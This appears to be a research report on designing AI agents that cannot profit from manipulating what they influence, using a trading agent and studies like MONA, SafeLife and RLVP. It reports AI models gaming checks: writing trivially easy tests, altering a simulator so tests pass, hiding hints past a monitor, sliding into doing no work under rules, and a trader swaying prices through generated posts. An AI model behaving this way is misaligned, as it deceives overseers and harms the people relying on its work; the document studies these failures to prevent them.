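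Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less with all three methods than with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The method removed an incentive to change people's tastes, but preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed each user the same topic.

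### Valuing trades at the unaffected price

Farquhar and colleagues did not apply their method to trading, but its effects in a simple market are easy to calculate. Suppose the designer treats the market price as delicate and values all the agent's trades and holdings at the unaffected price. If nobody can predict changes in the unaffected price, a share's expected value is the same at purchase and at sale. Every round trip then has zero expected value before trading costs, whatever the shape of the impact function. In the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, the two-speed trade that earned 0.00104 would score −0.00127, because only its temporary impact cost would remain.

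The designer doesn't have to match a penalty to the size of the fund's old holding, but does have to find every part of the reward that depends on the price.

The drawback is that the agent no longer tries to limit its permanent impact. To see how much this matters, take the same market with linear impact, so that δ is 1, and keep the other values at T = 21, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. An agent buys v units in each of the 21 steps. Its costs are

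temporary impact: κ · T · v² = 0.0063v²

permanent impact: θ · T(T − 1)/2 · v² = 0.0210v²

The total cost is 0.0273v², but an agent that values its trades at the unaffected market price counts only the cost of temporary impact, 0.0063v². Suppose each unit is worth 0.0026 more to the fund than its initial price. The table compares the best orders for an agent that counts all its costs and one that ignores permanent impact.

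| | Counts all impact | Ignores permanent impact |
|---|---|---|
| Units bought per step | 1.00 | 4.33 |
| Value gained | 0.0546 | 0.2366 |
| Cost of temporary impact | 0.0063 | 0.1183 |
| Cost of permanent impact | 0.0210 | 0.3943 |
| Real profit | 0.0273 | −0.2760 |
| Final rise in the price | 0.0021 | 0.0091 |

The second agent buys 4.3 times as much as it should and loses about ten times the profit it could have made. Training would not correct the mistake, because the agent would receive a reward of 0.1183 for this order. Both ratios are the same for any gain per unit. If the pension fund's agent overbought by the same factor, it would buy 1.7 million shares instead of 400,000 and raise the price by 87 cents instead of 20.

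The problem comes from letting the agent choose how much to buy. If the fund fixes the size of the order and permanent impact is linear, permanent impact costs the same on any schedule, so leaving it out of the reward doesn't change how a patient trader buys. If the designer also left out temporary impact, the agent would have no reason to spread its purchases, and a risk-averse agent would buy everything at once.

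The designer can avoid much of the damage by cutting more selectively. The formal definition of a path-specific effect allows the designer to remove individual arrows, and so to value the old holding at the unaffected price while charging the agent the real prices it pays. The fund's agent then gains nothing from a higher close but still tries to spend less on its purchases. This works if impact is linear, but if impact has a shape that makes round trips profitable, the agent can still make money from its trades.

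The designer could cover those cases too with a stricter rule, which charges the agent the higher of the real and unaffected prices when it buys and credits it with the lower when it sells. No trade could then score better than it would at the unaffected price, so no round trip would have a positive expected score. But the rule overcharges honest traders. An agent that bought 400,000 shares and later sold them would bear the $40,000 cost of pushing the price up but get no credit for selling at the higher price.

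### Variables that move together

All these rules assume that the designer can separate the price from everything else that affects the reward. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how this assumption can fail. In its example, a mobile game's matching system pairs a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon is powerful and buys it. To remove the incentive to do this, the designer has the system predict purchases as though the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

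If the match changes only the player's opinion of the weapon, the trick fails, as intended. But suppose the expensive weapon is a mace, and watching an opponent use it also teaches the player how to fight with one. The system's data include no player whose skill with maces has improved but whose opinion of them has not, so the data fit both a model in which opinion drives purchases and one in which skill does. If the system learns the model based on skill, holding opinion constant has no effect, and it keeps promoting the mace.

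A trading agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a fund rewards its agent for attracting new clients, and both a higher share price and favourable press coverage attract them. If the agent's purchases raise the price, and the rise always brings favourable coverage, the agent can't tell from the data which of the two attracts clients. An agent that attributes the new clients to the coverage would keep pushing the price up even after the designer had held the price constant in its calculations.

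Researchers who had developed the incentive diagrams agreed in a reply to the post that an agent may influence a variable it has no incentive to control. They had renamed the concept from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. One of the post's authors answered that this is more dangerous than ordinary side effects, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

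The method does work when the agent's whole gain comes through the variable that the designer holds constant. Another reader of the post describes a website that shows up to five links in turn, where a user who doesn't click a link leaves the site. A user clicks each link about cats with a probability of 50%. The probability for the first link about pandas is only 40%, but a user who clicks it then likes pandas enough to click all the rest. Five panda links therefore get 2.0 clicks on average, compared with 0.97 for five cat links. An agent that ignores the change in taste values the panda links at only 0.66 clicks and chooses cats.

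### Ignoring the results of later steps

Many manipulations, such as a pump and dump, take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches them by passing the profit from the final sale back to the purchases that made it possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) stops this transfer by training the agent at each step only on the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future. The agent can still follow long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. The paper uses the same test on a causal diagram to prove that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards.

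The MONA experiments used language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. In another task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to notice. MONA prevented this when a separate rater judged the summary, but the hidden hints returned when the summary was judged by simulating the rest of the task and checking the result.

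For a trading agent, MONA would remove the training signal that links early purchases to a later sale at an inflated price. An overseer would have to judge each purchase without looking at simulated trading profits, since using them would probably bring back the incentive to inflate the price. MONA has no effect on manipulation that takes a single step. If the reward at each step includes the market value of the agent's holding, one large purchase can raise the reward immediately by raising the price. A designer would still need to value the holding at the unaffected price.

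### When influence does harm without a motive

Removing the incentive is enough only in a stable environment, where unmotivated influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box. Someone who presses the right spots can open it easily, but fumbling with it, or even using it as a mallet, won't open it. They also give the example of a program that makes users type out a full command before it deletes their files, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop anyone who intends it.

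A single natural behaviour that causes harm shows that a system is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a system is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability may be reasonable to assume for systems that already withstand competitive pressures. Thousands of traders push on market prices every day, but they limit their impact because they pay for it. Their trading is therefore little evidence of how stable prices would be under an agent whose reward leaves that cost out, like the one that bought 4.3 times too much.

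An agent can also cause harm just by doing its task. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A recommender that does not aim to change the user's views would still choose that content. Similarly, an agent that buys shares because their price is rising pushes the price up further, just when other trend followers are buying too. It may do so without intending to move the price, in Ward and colleagues' sense of intention.

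Whether a designer also needs an impact penalty therefore depends on the agent's size and what it can gain. If the agent is too small for its trades to hurt anyone, or a person fixes the size of its orders, a path-specific objective may be enough. If the agent has no stake in the price and cannot profit from round trips, it has no incentive to manipulate the price, and a penalty alone can deal with side effects. The pension fund's agent needs both if it chooses how much to buy and holds two million shares valued at the close. The path-specific valuation removes the gain from a higher close, so the designer can set the penalty according to the harm the agent does to other traders.

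A penalty is also useful because estimates of the unaffected price are imprecise. Suppose the fund's impact model predicts only three quarters of the agent's true impact. When the agent raises the price by 20 cents, the designer subtracts 15, and the old holding still appears to gain 5 cents a share. The agent behaves as though it held 500,000 shares instead of two million. In the earlier example of buying before the close and selling the next day, its maximum profit falls from $1 million to $62,500. If the model instead overestimated impact by a quarter, the agent could earn the same amount by pushing the price down.

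A penalty can remove the agent's remaining gain from moving the price. With the model that underestimates impact, the penalty would have to be about $670,000 per dollar of predicted price movement. Without the path-specific valuation, it would have to be about $2.7 million per dollar, four times as much, and the agent would also pay it on honest orders.

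## How much capability does an agent lose when its impact is limited?

Suppose the pension fund's agent can choose how many shares to buy and expects each to end up worth 20 cents more than its opening price, whatever the fund does. The following calculation of what a limit would cost uses only standard impact formulas, but it is not from a published source. It ignores spreads and temporary impact.

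Let impact I grow with order size Q to the power c, and let g be the expected gain per share. A buyer who trades gradually then pays an average of I/(1 + c) extra per share, so

profit = Q · (g − I/(1 + c))

Profit is highest when I equals g, because at that point the next share costs as much as it is worth. If a designer caps impact at a fraction x of that level, the order shrinks to x^(1/c) of its best size, and

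share of best profit kept = x^(1/c) · (1 + c − x)/c

With linear impact (c = 1) this is x(2 − x), and with square-root impact (c = ½) it is x²(3 − 2x).

| Impact allowed | Order size, linear | Profit, linear | Order size, square root | Profit, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 81% | 97% |
| 75% | 75% | 94% | 56% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
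| 25% | 25% | 44% | 6% | 16% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 1% | 3% |

Suppose the best order is 400,000 shares, with an impact of 20 cents, under both linear impact and the square-root law. If impact is linear, a cap of 10 cents reduces the order to 200,000 shares and the profit from $40,000 to $30,000. Under the square-root law, the same cap reduces the order to 100,000 shares and the profit from $26,700 to $13,300.

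A mild cap on price impact reduces the agent's profit only slightly, because the last shares it buys earn almost nothing. Under the square-root law, a tight cap reduces profit a lot, because the first shares move the price most and even a small order uses up much of the allowed impact.

A fixed cap also takes a larger share of a better forecaster's profit. The 10-cent cap halves the agent's profit when the shares it finds would gain 20 cents. If they would gain 40 cents instead, its best order under the square-root law would be 1.6 million shares, for a profit of $213,000. With the cap it would still buy only 100,000 shares and earn $33,300, which is 84% less.

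### How impact limits real trading strategies

Price impact limits how large a strategy can profitably grow, even when no designer sets a limit. In the example, the agent would earn nothing if it bought 800,000 shares under linear impact, or 900,000 under the square-root law. Fund managers use the term capacity for the amount of money a strategy can handle before its own impact eliminates its profit.

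Hey and colleagues, whose trading rule balances expected gains against impact, cite two studies of how much price impact matters to investors. Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz found in trading records from the investment firm AQR that impact cost about ten times as much as other trading expenses, such as the spread. Busse and co-authors found that even mutual funds face capacity constraints and respond by adjusting their portfolios less often and moving into assets that are easier to trade. An AI agent under an impact limit could adapt similarly, so the table probably overstates the loss for an agent with several ways to do its task.

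An impact limit reduces an agent's capability more when the agent has to act quickly. In one of Hey and colleagues' illustrations, a strategy trades on company earnings and expects a gain of 0.90%. If the forecast stayed useful all day, the best impact would be two thirds of that, or 0.60%. But the forecast becomes less useful while the strategy is trading, so the strategy has to trade faster and the best impact rises to 0.80%. A cap of 0.60% would have no effect in the first case, but in the second it would stop the strategy from trading as fast as it should.

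### The cost of a wrong impact model

Suppose the agent no longer knows its impact exactly, and its model predicts only half of the true impact under the square-root law. The agent keeps buying until the predicted impact is 20 cents. By then the true impact is 40 cents and the agent owns 1.6 million shares. It has paid an average of 26.7 cents extra per share for shares that gain 20 cents, so it loses $107,000. If its model had predicted twice the true impact, it would have bought 100,000 shares and made half of the maximum profit.

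*The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) reports the same asymmetry. The researchers fitted an impact model to about 190,000 futures orders that the firm CFM placed between 2012 and 2022, then calculated what a trader would earn with the wrong settings. The best-fitting exponent was 0.48, and impact faded with a time constant of 0.2 days.

A price impact model with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.48 explains only half as much of the variation in prices. But it overstates the cost of large orders, so a trader who uses it buys too little, which rarely turns a winning strategy into a losing one. An exponent that is too low understates that cost, and the trader buys too much. If the exponent is below a critical value, expected profit falls as the forecasts improve, because the trader's orders become even more oversized.

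Errors about how long impact lasts are harder to notice. If the trader's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the model's fit to prices worsens by less than 2%, but the effect on profit can be enormous. The trader should accept more impact when a forecast fades quickly compared with the impact, so a trader who thinks impact lasts longer than it does will trade too aggressively. For a forecast that fades over one day, Hey and colleagues' formula with square-root impact implies that a trader who estimates 2 days instead of 0.2 loses about 12 times the profit that was available. A trader who estimates 0.02 days keeps more than 90% of it. (The formula treats the strength of impact as the same in each case, which is only roughly true.)

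They recommend choosing plausible settings that lead to more cautious trading. *Unwinding Stochastic Order Flow* (2023) gives similar advice to dealers who take on their clients' trades and must decide when to pass them on to the market. Its simulations favour the more conservative strategy when the dealer is unsure how strongly one client order predicts the next.

An impact limit can therefore raise an agent's profit when the agent's model is wrong. A cap of 400,000 shares would turn the $107,000 loss into a profit of $26,700. A 20-cent cap on *predicted* impact would not help, because the faulty model predicts exactly 20 cents for the oversized order. The limit has to be based on something other than that model.

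### Side-effect penalties in SafeLife

Tests on AI agents have to measure capability as task reward. An early test outside tiny gridworlds used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. The agent earns reward for building patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns elsewhere earn it no reward, and it can easily destroy them, sometimes just by walking past. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the game had run without the agent.

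Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to this game in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their single auxiliary goal came from a small neural network trained to compress images of the game into one number. Agents with and without the penalty used the same learning algorithm, PPO.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
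|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

On the second task the penalised agent was also slower, averaging about 780 steps per episode instead of 472. The results depended on which levels the game generated. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same settings, the penalised agent earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused just over half the side effects.

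The increase in task reward is surprising. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty could not raise the reward of an agent that already played perfectly, and they suggest that this one happened to guide learning in a useful direction. A different algorithm, DQN, eventually earned more on the first task with no penalty, so part of the apparent gain comes from comparing against a weak baseline. The results show that a penalty need not reduce reward much for agents that are far from perfect, but they do not measure the loss for an agent near the limit of what is possible, like the trader in the table.

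The amount of capability lost depends on how impact is measured. On the three tasks without random new cells, an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state avoided side effects at least as well as one with a more sophisticated penalty, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the world kept changing whatever the agent did, and the agent with the simpler penalty usually wandered about and earned nothing.

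### Penalising named acts

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalised specific acts instead of change in general. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. Fixed rules checked each command and subtracted reward for destructive ones, such as deleting a whole directory or a database. The agent also earned credit for complying with the rules, on top of its usual reward for finishing the task. The table gives means and standard deviations over five training runs.

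| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80% even though the agent kept working. But these figures are weak evidence of how much capability the agent lost, because the model rarely completed a task in either case. With so few runs, the true effect on completion could be anything from a loss of most of the successes to a gain of several percentage points. Simpler tasks in system administration and customer service give better evidence. The agents still completed most of these tasks, while the share of episodes without a violation rose from near zero to almost 100%.

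The agent lost little capability under the penalty because it did not need the forbidden acts. Li and Shi call such rules outcome-neutral, meaning that breaking them does not determine whether the task succeeds. An agent can usually repair a program without deleting the database, but the pension fund's agent has to buy 400,000 shares, and every purchase adds to its impact.

Rules that get in the way of the task reduce how much useful work an agent does, even when they name specific acts. In a simulation of airline customer service, a general rule required the agent to confirm before taking certain risky steps. The agent learned that avoiding those steps altogether was the easiest way to comply, and within a few rounds of training it had stopped doing useful work. Rules based on the airline's own procedures avoided this collapse, but agents that followed them earned no more on average than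 agents trained only on results.

Agents have also lost little capability under other targeted methods when they did not need what those methods removed. Farquhar and colleagues' recommenders stayed about as accurate when they stopped gaining from changes in users' tastes. Byrd's trading agents lost about two thirds of their profit when penalised for spoofing, but much of that profit had depended on misleading other traders, so the drop is a poor measure of lost capability.

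A different drawback of targeted penalties is that someone has to list the acts to penalize. Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand and regard automating this as an open problem. Their agent would receive no penalty for a destructive act that the rules did not cover.

### Does a safe penalty leave an agent that does nothing?

A common objection to impact penalties is that one strong enough to be safe would stop the agent from acting at all. Lindner and colleagues explain how this can happen in an environment where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, so that merely moving around might eventually change the weather. A penalty that counts all such changes outweighs the reward for ordinary actions, and lowering its weight until the agent can move also lets the agent do serious damage. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because an agent that predicts consequences in more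 detail predicts more changes that the penalty counts. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, since small actions can still change coarse features such as the weather.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* makes part of the objection exact. It proves that if every action except a safe default carries some penalty, the agent always chooses the default once the weight reaches

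the largest value of (gain from an action over the default) ÷ (penalty for that action)

This holds for a finite number of situations and actions. The result is presented as a safety feature because it guarantees that a high enough weight will stop all harm. If some useful actions offer more gain per unit of penalty than every harmful action, a designer can set a weight that rules out the harmful actions and leaves those useful ones. Otherwise, a weight that rules out all harm may also rule out all useful work.

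In the text adventure game, a strict limit can leave an agent scoring little more than one that always takes the safest available choice. The always-safe agent scored 35 points, 19 fewer than the unrestrained agent. When the method's target was 10% violations, the agent kept about three quarters of that 19-point advantage. When the target was 5%, it kept only about a quarter, and scores varied so much between runs that even this gain is uncertain.

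The safest choice can serve as a baseline for constraining an agent's behaviour or for judging its performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that research on side effects uses a baseline only for the first purpose. To learn whether a limited agent is worth having, a designer needs to compare its performance with what people would achieve without it.

One reply to the objection is to start with an impact allowance of zero and raise it in small steps until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that a small change in the penalty's weight could make the agent go directly from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. The pension fund example shows that this can happen with a penalty but not with a cap.

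Under the square-root law, suppose the agent expects its 20-cent gain and pays a penalty proportional to its impact. If the rate is above $150,000 per dollar of price movement, it buys nothing. Just below that rate, it buys 225,000 shares and raises the price by 15 cents. Its trading profit is then $22,500, barely more than the penalty. No rate makes it choose a smaller order, because the first shares move the price most and so carry the heaviest penalty. Once the agent has bought enough to justify those shares, the rest are cheap. A designer who wanted an impact of 10 cents could not get it by adjusting the rate, although Lindner and colleagues' reading of the weight suggests that every cap has a matching one. (With linear impact there is no such jump. The order shrinks steadily as the rate rises and reaches zero at $400,000.)

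With a cap, the agent's behaviour changes gradually as the limit rises. The agent buys 1,000 shares with a cap of 1 cent, 4,000 with a cap of 2 cents, and 100,000 with a cap of 10 cents. The designer can stop at any level and look for harm before raising the cap further.

This makes the reply convincing for agents whose harm grows steadily with measured impact, but less so if the measure misses some kinds of harm, because a low allowance may then permit them from the start. A firm that stops early also earns much less than one that does not. In the table, raising the allowance from 25% to 50% roughly triples the profit under the square-root law. Turner and colleagues warn that when a penalty lowers performance, developers may compromise on safety to gain a competitive advantage.

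The SafeLife experiments do not test this reply, because they adjusted the limit in the opposite direction. The agent began with almost no penalty, and the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. If the weight was too large before the agent had adapted, the agent did nothing. In runs with much higher final weights, it stopped moving. Li and Shi saw a similar collapse when they trained a theorem-proving model with only a penalty for errors and no reward for finished proofs. The model's success rate fell to roughly zero in all three runs, since the easiest way to avoid errors is not to attempt a proof. These results can help developers train agents in a simulator, where a careless early agent does no harm, but starting with a loose limit would be much riskier in the real world.

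### When the objective is wrong

All these comparisons treat a lower task score as a loss, but if the task reward is wrong, a lower score may be an improvement. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this case for objectives that judge an agent only by the outcomes it produces. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which risks a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get even one software change accepted.

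Their first theorem concerns a fully capable agent that maximises a fixed objective. For the agent's expected performance to reach a chosen safety threshold V, the objective must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V, v)

Here v is roughly the true value that results from pursuing an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, and p is the best chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

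D(V, v) = V · log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))

D is large when safe outcomes are rare. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to produce a given safe outcome, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the total is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues consider much rarer outcomes. They suppose that identifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and multiply this by millions or billions of alternatives. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be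 enormous in this version, but real preferences may generalise much further.

Another of their theorems, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited agents. It covers an agent that maximises

(pressure × expected reward) − distance from uninformed behaviour

Uninformed behaviour is the best the agent could do without knowing anything about its environment or what the designer wants. The theorem is that, however little information the designer can provide, some objective and some level of pressure will make the agent do better than this. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value.

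This proves that a limited agent can be useful even when its objective is badly incomplete. It does not establish which objective or how much pressure a designer should use, and the improvement could be tiny. The limit keeps the agent's choices close to uninformed ones, whereas an impact penalty measures changes in the environment. An agent could therefore stay close to its usual behaviour and still cause great damage with one unusual command.

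The trader that underestimates its impact by half is a small example of the same pattern. Its objective is wrong because it undercounts costs. As its position limit rises from zero, its true profit grows until the limit reaches 400,000 shares, then shrinks and turns into a loss. The fund can find the best limit by trying different ones and checking its accounts, if it can afford to lose money for a few days. A designer who is trying to avoid a catastrophe can't raise the limit past its best value to find it. Marklund and colleagues note that limits on capability also reduce the value an AI system can produce. They suggest updating the objective as the agent works, so that the designer can correct the objective when the agent does something unexpected.

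## Which lessons from markets carry over to other agents?

The pension fund can search for the right limit by trial and error because most of its mistakes are small, frequent and temporary. An AI agent that manages a company's files or writes its emails may make mistakes that are large, rare or permanent. A trader's influence is easier to limit than that of other agents in some ways and harder in others.

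### Rare acts

Analysts estimate price impact from thousands of similar orders, but an agent's worst act, such as deleting a company's only archive of old contracts, may happen only once, and the agent's ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to it. After 10,000 deletions without harm, a designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 3,300 deletions are harmful, but only if the next file is like the earlier ones. The guarantee in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* covers only the average violation rate, so an agent with a tolerated rate of 1% can commit about 100 violations in 10,000 steps, and deleting the archive may be one of them.

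Repetition therefore makes markets an easier case, but it helps less with the orders that matter most. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) applied two impact formulas, fitted to about 400,000 orders in US stocks, to five crashes for which data on the selling had become public.

| Event | Sales as a share of daily volume | Actual fall | Fall predicted by linear formula | Fall predicted by square-root formula |
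|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1929 | 265% | 25% | 46% | 3.9% |
| Crash of 1987 | 67% | 32% | 17% | 1.3% |
| One investor's futures sales, three days later | 2.3% | 22% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 28% | 9.4% | 11% | 0.7% |
| Flash crash of May 2010 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The linear formula includes an adjustment so that trading the same fraction of daily volume moves a large, busy market further than a single stock. For individual stocks, the square-root formula fits somewhat better overall, but the linear formula fits slightly better for the largest 1% of orders in the most active stocks. For the crashes, the two formulas' predictions differ by a factor of 4 to 15. The five crashes are not a fair sample, because they leave out large sales that no crash followed, and news or panic may have added to the falls. Even so, a designer who had only the ordinary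 orders could not have known which formula to trust.

Developers of other agents can repeat an action many times in simulation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents through evaluations such as ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the real tools. A tester can then let an agent delete the same archive a thousand times. But the simulation has to include what the company would lose with the archive, and the designer may not have foreseen that loss.

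### Damage that lasts

Two of the five crashes, the futures sales in 1987 and the flash crash in 2010, reversed within minutes. Prices often recover because other traders can profit by pushing them back. But if an agent deletes an archive, it can be recovered only if somebody has kept a copy.

Even in markets, recovery depends on other traders, and they can leave. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing US stocks and bets against the best-performing ones. It lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August 2007, then gained 5.92% on 10 August. A fund that kept its full positions throughout would have lost about 1% over the four days, while one that halved them just before the rebound would have lost about 4%. Many real funds did cut their positions, so they did not fully recover when prices did. In a follow-up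 study with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) concluded from further simulations that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August, when other traders most needed someone to trade with.

Outside markets, an agent may have to work out for itself what will recover. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the game described in the previous section, including some levels designed to test this ability. Some patterns in these levels regrow after the agent disturbs them and others don't, though the immediate damage looks similar. A safe agent should disturb only the patterns that regrow.

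A penalty based on reachability seems suited to this problem because it targets changes the agent cannot undo, but even harmless actions can look irreversible when the environment changes at random. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that nearly every state the agent visits in such an environment is unique, so the agent can't return exactly to any of them, whatever it does.

### When every action changes everything

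In a chaotic environment, a penalty can be about as large for a harmless action as for a harmful one, so the agent may do nothing. Lindner and colleagues call this an inaction incentive. It is most serious when common actions, such as moving, have unpredictable effects. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have unpredictable effects, the agent can avoid them and still do its task.

Prices are noisy too, but a penalty on price impact doesn't stop an agent from trading, because analysts define impact as an average. Suppose a designer instead penalizes the difference between the closing prices in two simulations of the pension fund's market, one with the agent and one without it. If one extra order is enough to change who trades with whom for the rest of the day, the two prices are practically independent, each with a standard deviation of $1. They differ by an average of $1.13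 if the agent buys a single share and $1.14 if it buys 400,000. At $1 million per dollar of difference, the penalty is $1.13 million for the first share and only about $11,000 for the other 399,999 together, so the agent does best to buy nothing.

If the designer instead runs each simulation many times and compares the average closing prices, most of the noise cancels. The penalty is then $200,000 for the whole order and, under the square-root law, about $300 for one share. Many models of price impact avoid the problem even in a single pair of runs, because they represent news as a random term that the agent's trades do not affect. Two runs with the same news differ only by the agent's impact.

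Armstrong and Levinstein make the general case for comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes. In their example, an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election. Partly as a result, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The choice of breakfast changed the result, but nobody could have predicted how, so it hardly changed the probability that Alice would win. They add that an AI's inability to predict chaotic events helps separate accidental effects like this one from deliberate ones.

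Lindner and colleagues recommend the same approach, but in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that used it. SafeLife already used a similar comparison to score agents. When an episode ends, the program runs the game for another 1,000 steps without the agent and records how often each cell is alive. It does the same for a game in which the agent never acted, then measures the difference between the two sets of averages. Some random variation remains, so two games without any agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. Reducing this to 1% would take about 100,000 steps.

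This method works because patterns in SafeLife settle down or keep varying in the same way, so an average over time can replace an average over many games. A share price has no fixed level that it varies around, so analysts have to average over many separate orders.

A penalty on average impact also gives too little weight to rare disasters. If an order has a 1% chance of setting off a fall as large as the 2010 flash crash, that risk adds only 2.6 cents to its average impact on a $50 share. The fund's ordinary purchase has an average impact of 20 cents, so it would be penalized more than the risk of a crash.

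### Influence through other channels

A trader affects prices mainly through its orders, which the exchange records. In a 2025 experiment, Byrd let a trading agent also influence prices through social media posts. The experiment replayed historical Nasdaq orders from five days for eight companies and one index fund. The agent could own up to 1,000 shares or bet against up to 1,000. About every 30 seconds, it chose a trade and a number between −1 and 1. The program turned this number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and asked a small language model, Llama 3.2, to write a post about the stock with that sentiment.

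About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of posts, some from the agent and others that Byrd had generated beforehand. It used another model to classify their mood and traded accordingly. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it was not told what its actions meant.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could post and 180 in which it could not. Posting raised its average profit by about 50%, from $533 to $803 a day, and profits rose for seven of the nine securities. The trader who read the posts lost 14% more. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence prices through its posts.

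The evidence for this is weaker than a 50% increase suggests. The second trader lost only about $2.50 more per day on average, which accounts for very little of the agent's extra $270. Some of the rest may have come from the replayed orders, which could not adapt to the agent. Results also varied so much that, if the trials were independent, the $270 difference would have a standard error of about $200. Comparing the two conditions day by day might give a more precise estimate, but Byrd reports only summary statistics for each security. The agent also faced the same hour of trading in the test as in training, and the second trader could not learn to distrust the posts.

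The experiment does show how an agent can influence a market despite a limit on its trades. The agent never holds more than 1,000 shares, and the orders that follow its posts come from someone else's account. An inaction baseline would in principle cover the posts, because they wouldn't exist without the agent. But a designer who predicts impact only from the agent's own trades gets the same prediction whether or not it posts. Valuing the agent's shares at an unaffected price based on that prediction would also miss the effect of the posts.

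Influence is easier to track in markets, because regulators and designers at least know that a trader affects others mainly through prices. An agent that writes messages has its effects mostly through what other people do. A log can record that it sent an email, but not what the recipient did as a result.

### Many agents, each under its limit

Suppose that instead of one fund buying 400,000 shares, 100 funds each buy 4,000 on the same day. Each could stay within a limit of 2 cents, but together they could still raise the price by 20 cents.

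Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, tested whether impacts combine in this way, using 7.7 million metaorders that institutions placed in US stocks between 2007 and 2010. They compared formulas that add up the separate impacts of the orders with formulas that add up the orders first. The best fit was close to

impact = Y · σ · √((Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N)/V)

where sales count as negative. If the total is negative, the formula uses its size and the price falls. The market therefore responds mainly to the total, however many investors share it. Even this formula explained only 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes, so it describes averages and is of little use for predicting a particular day.

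The following figures apply the formula to the pension fund's 400,000 shares, divided equally between different numbers of buyers.

| Number of buyers | Impact of one buyer trading alone | Actual rise when all buy | Reduction if one buyer stays out | Sum of these reductions over all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| 10 | 6.3 cents | 20 cents | 1.0 cent | 10.3 cents |
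| 100 | 2 cents | 20 cents | 0.1 cents | 10.0 cents |

If the inaction baseline removes one agent at a time, each of the 100 buyers is penalized for raising the price by 0.1 cents. These amounts add up to 10 cents, half of the rise the buyers cause together. If impact were linear, they would add up to the full 20 cents.

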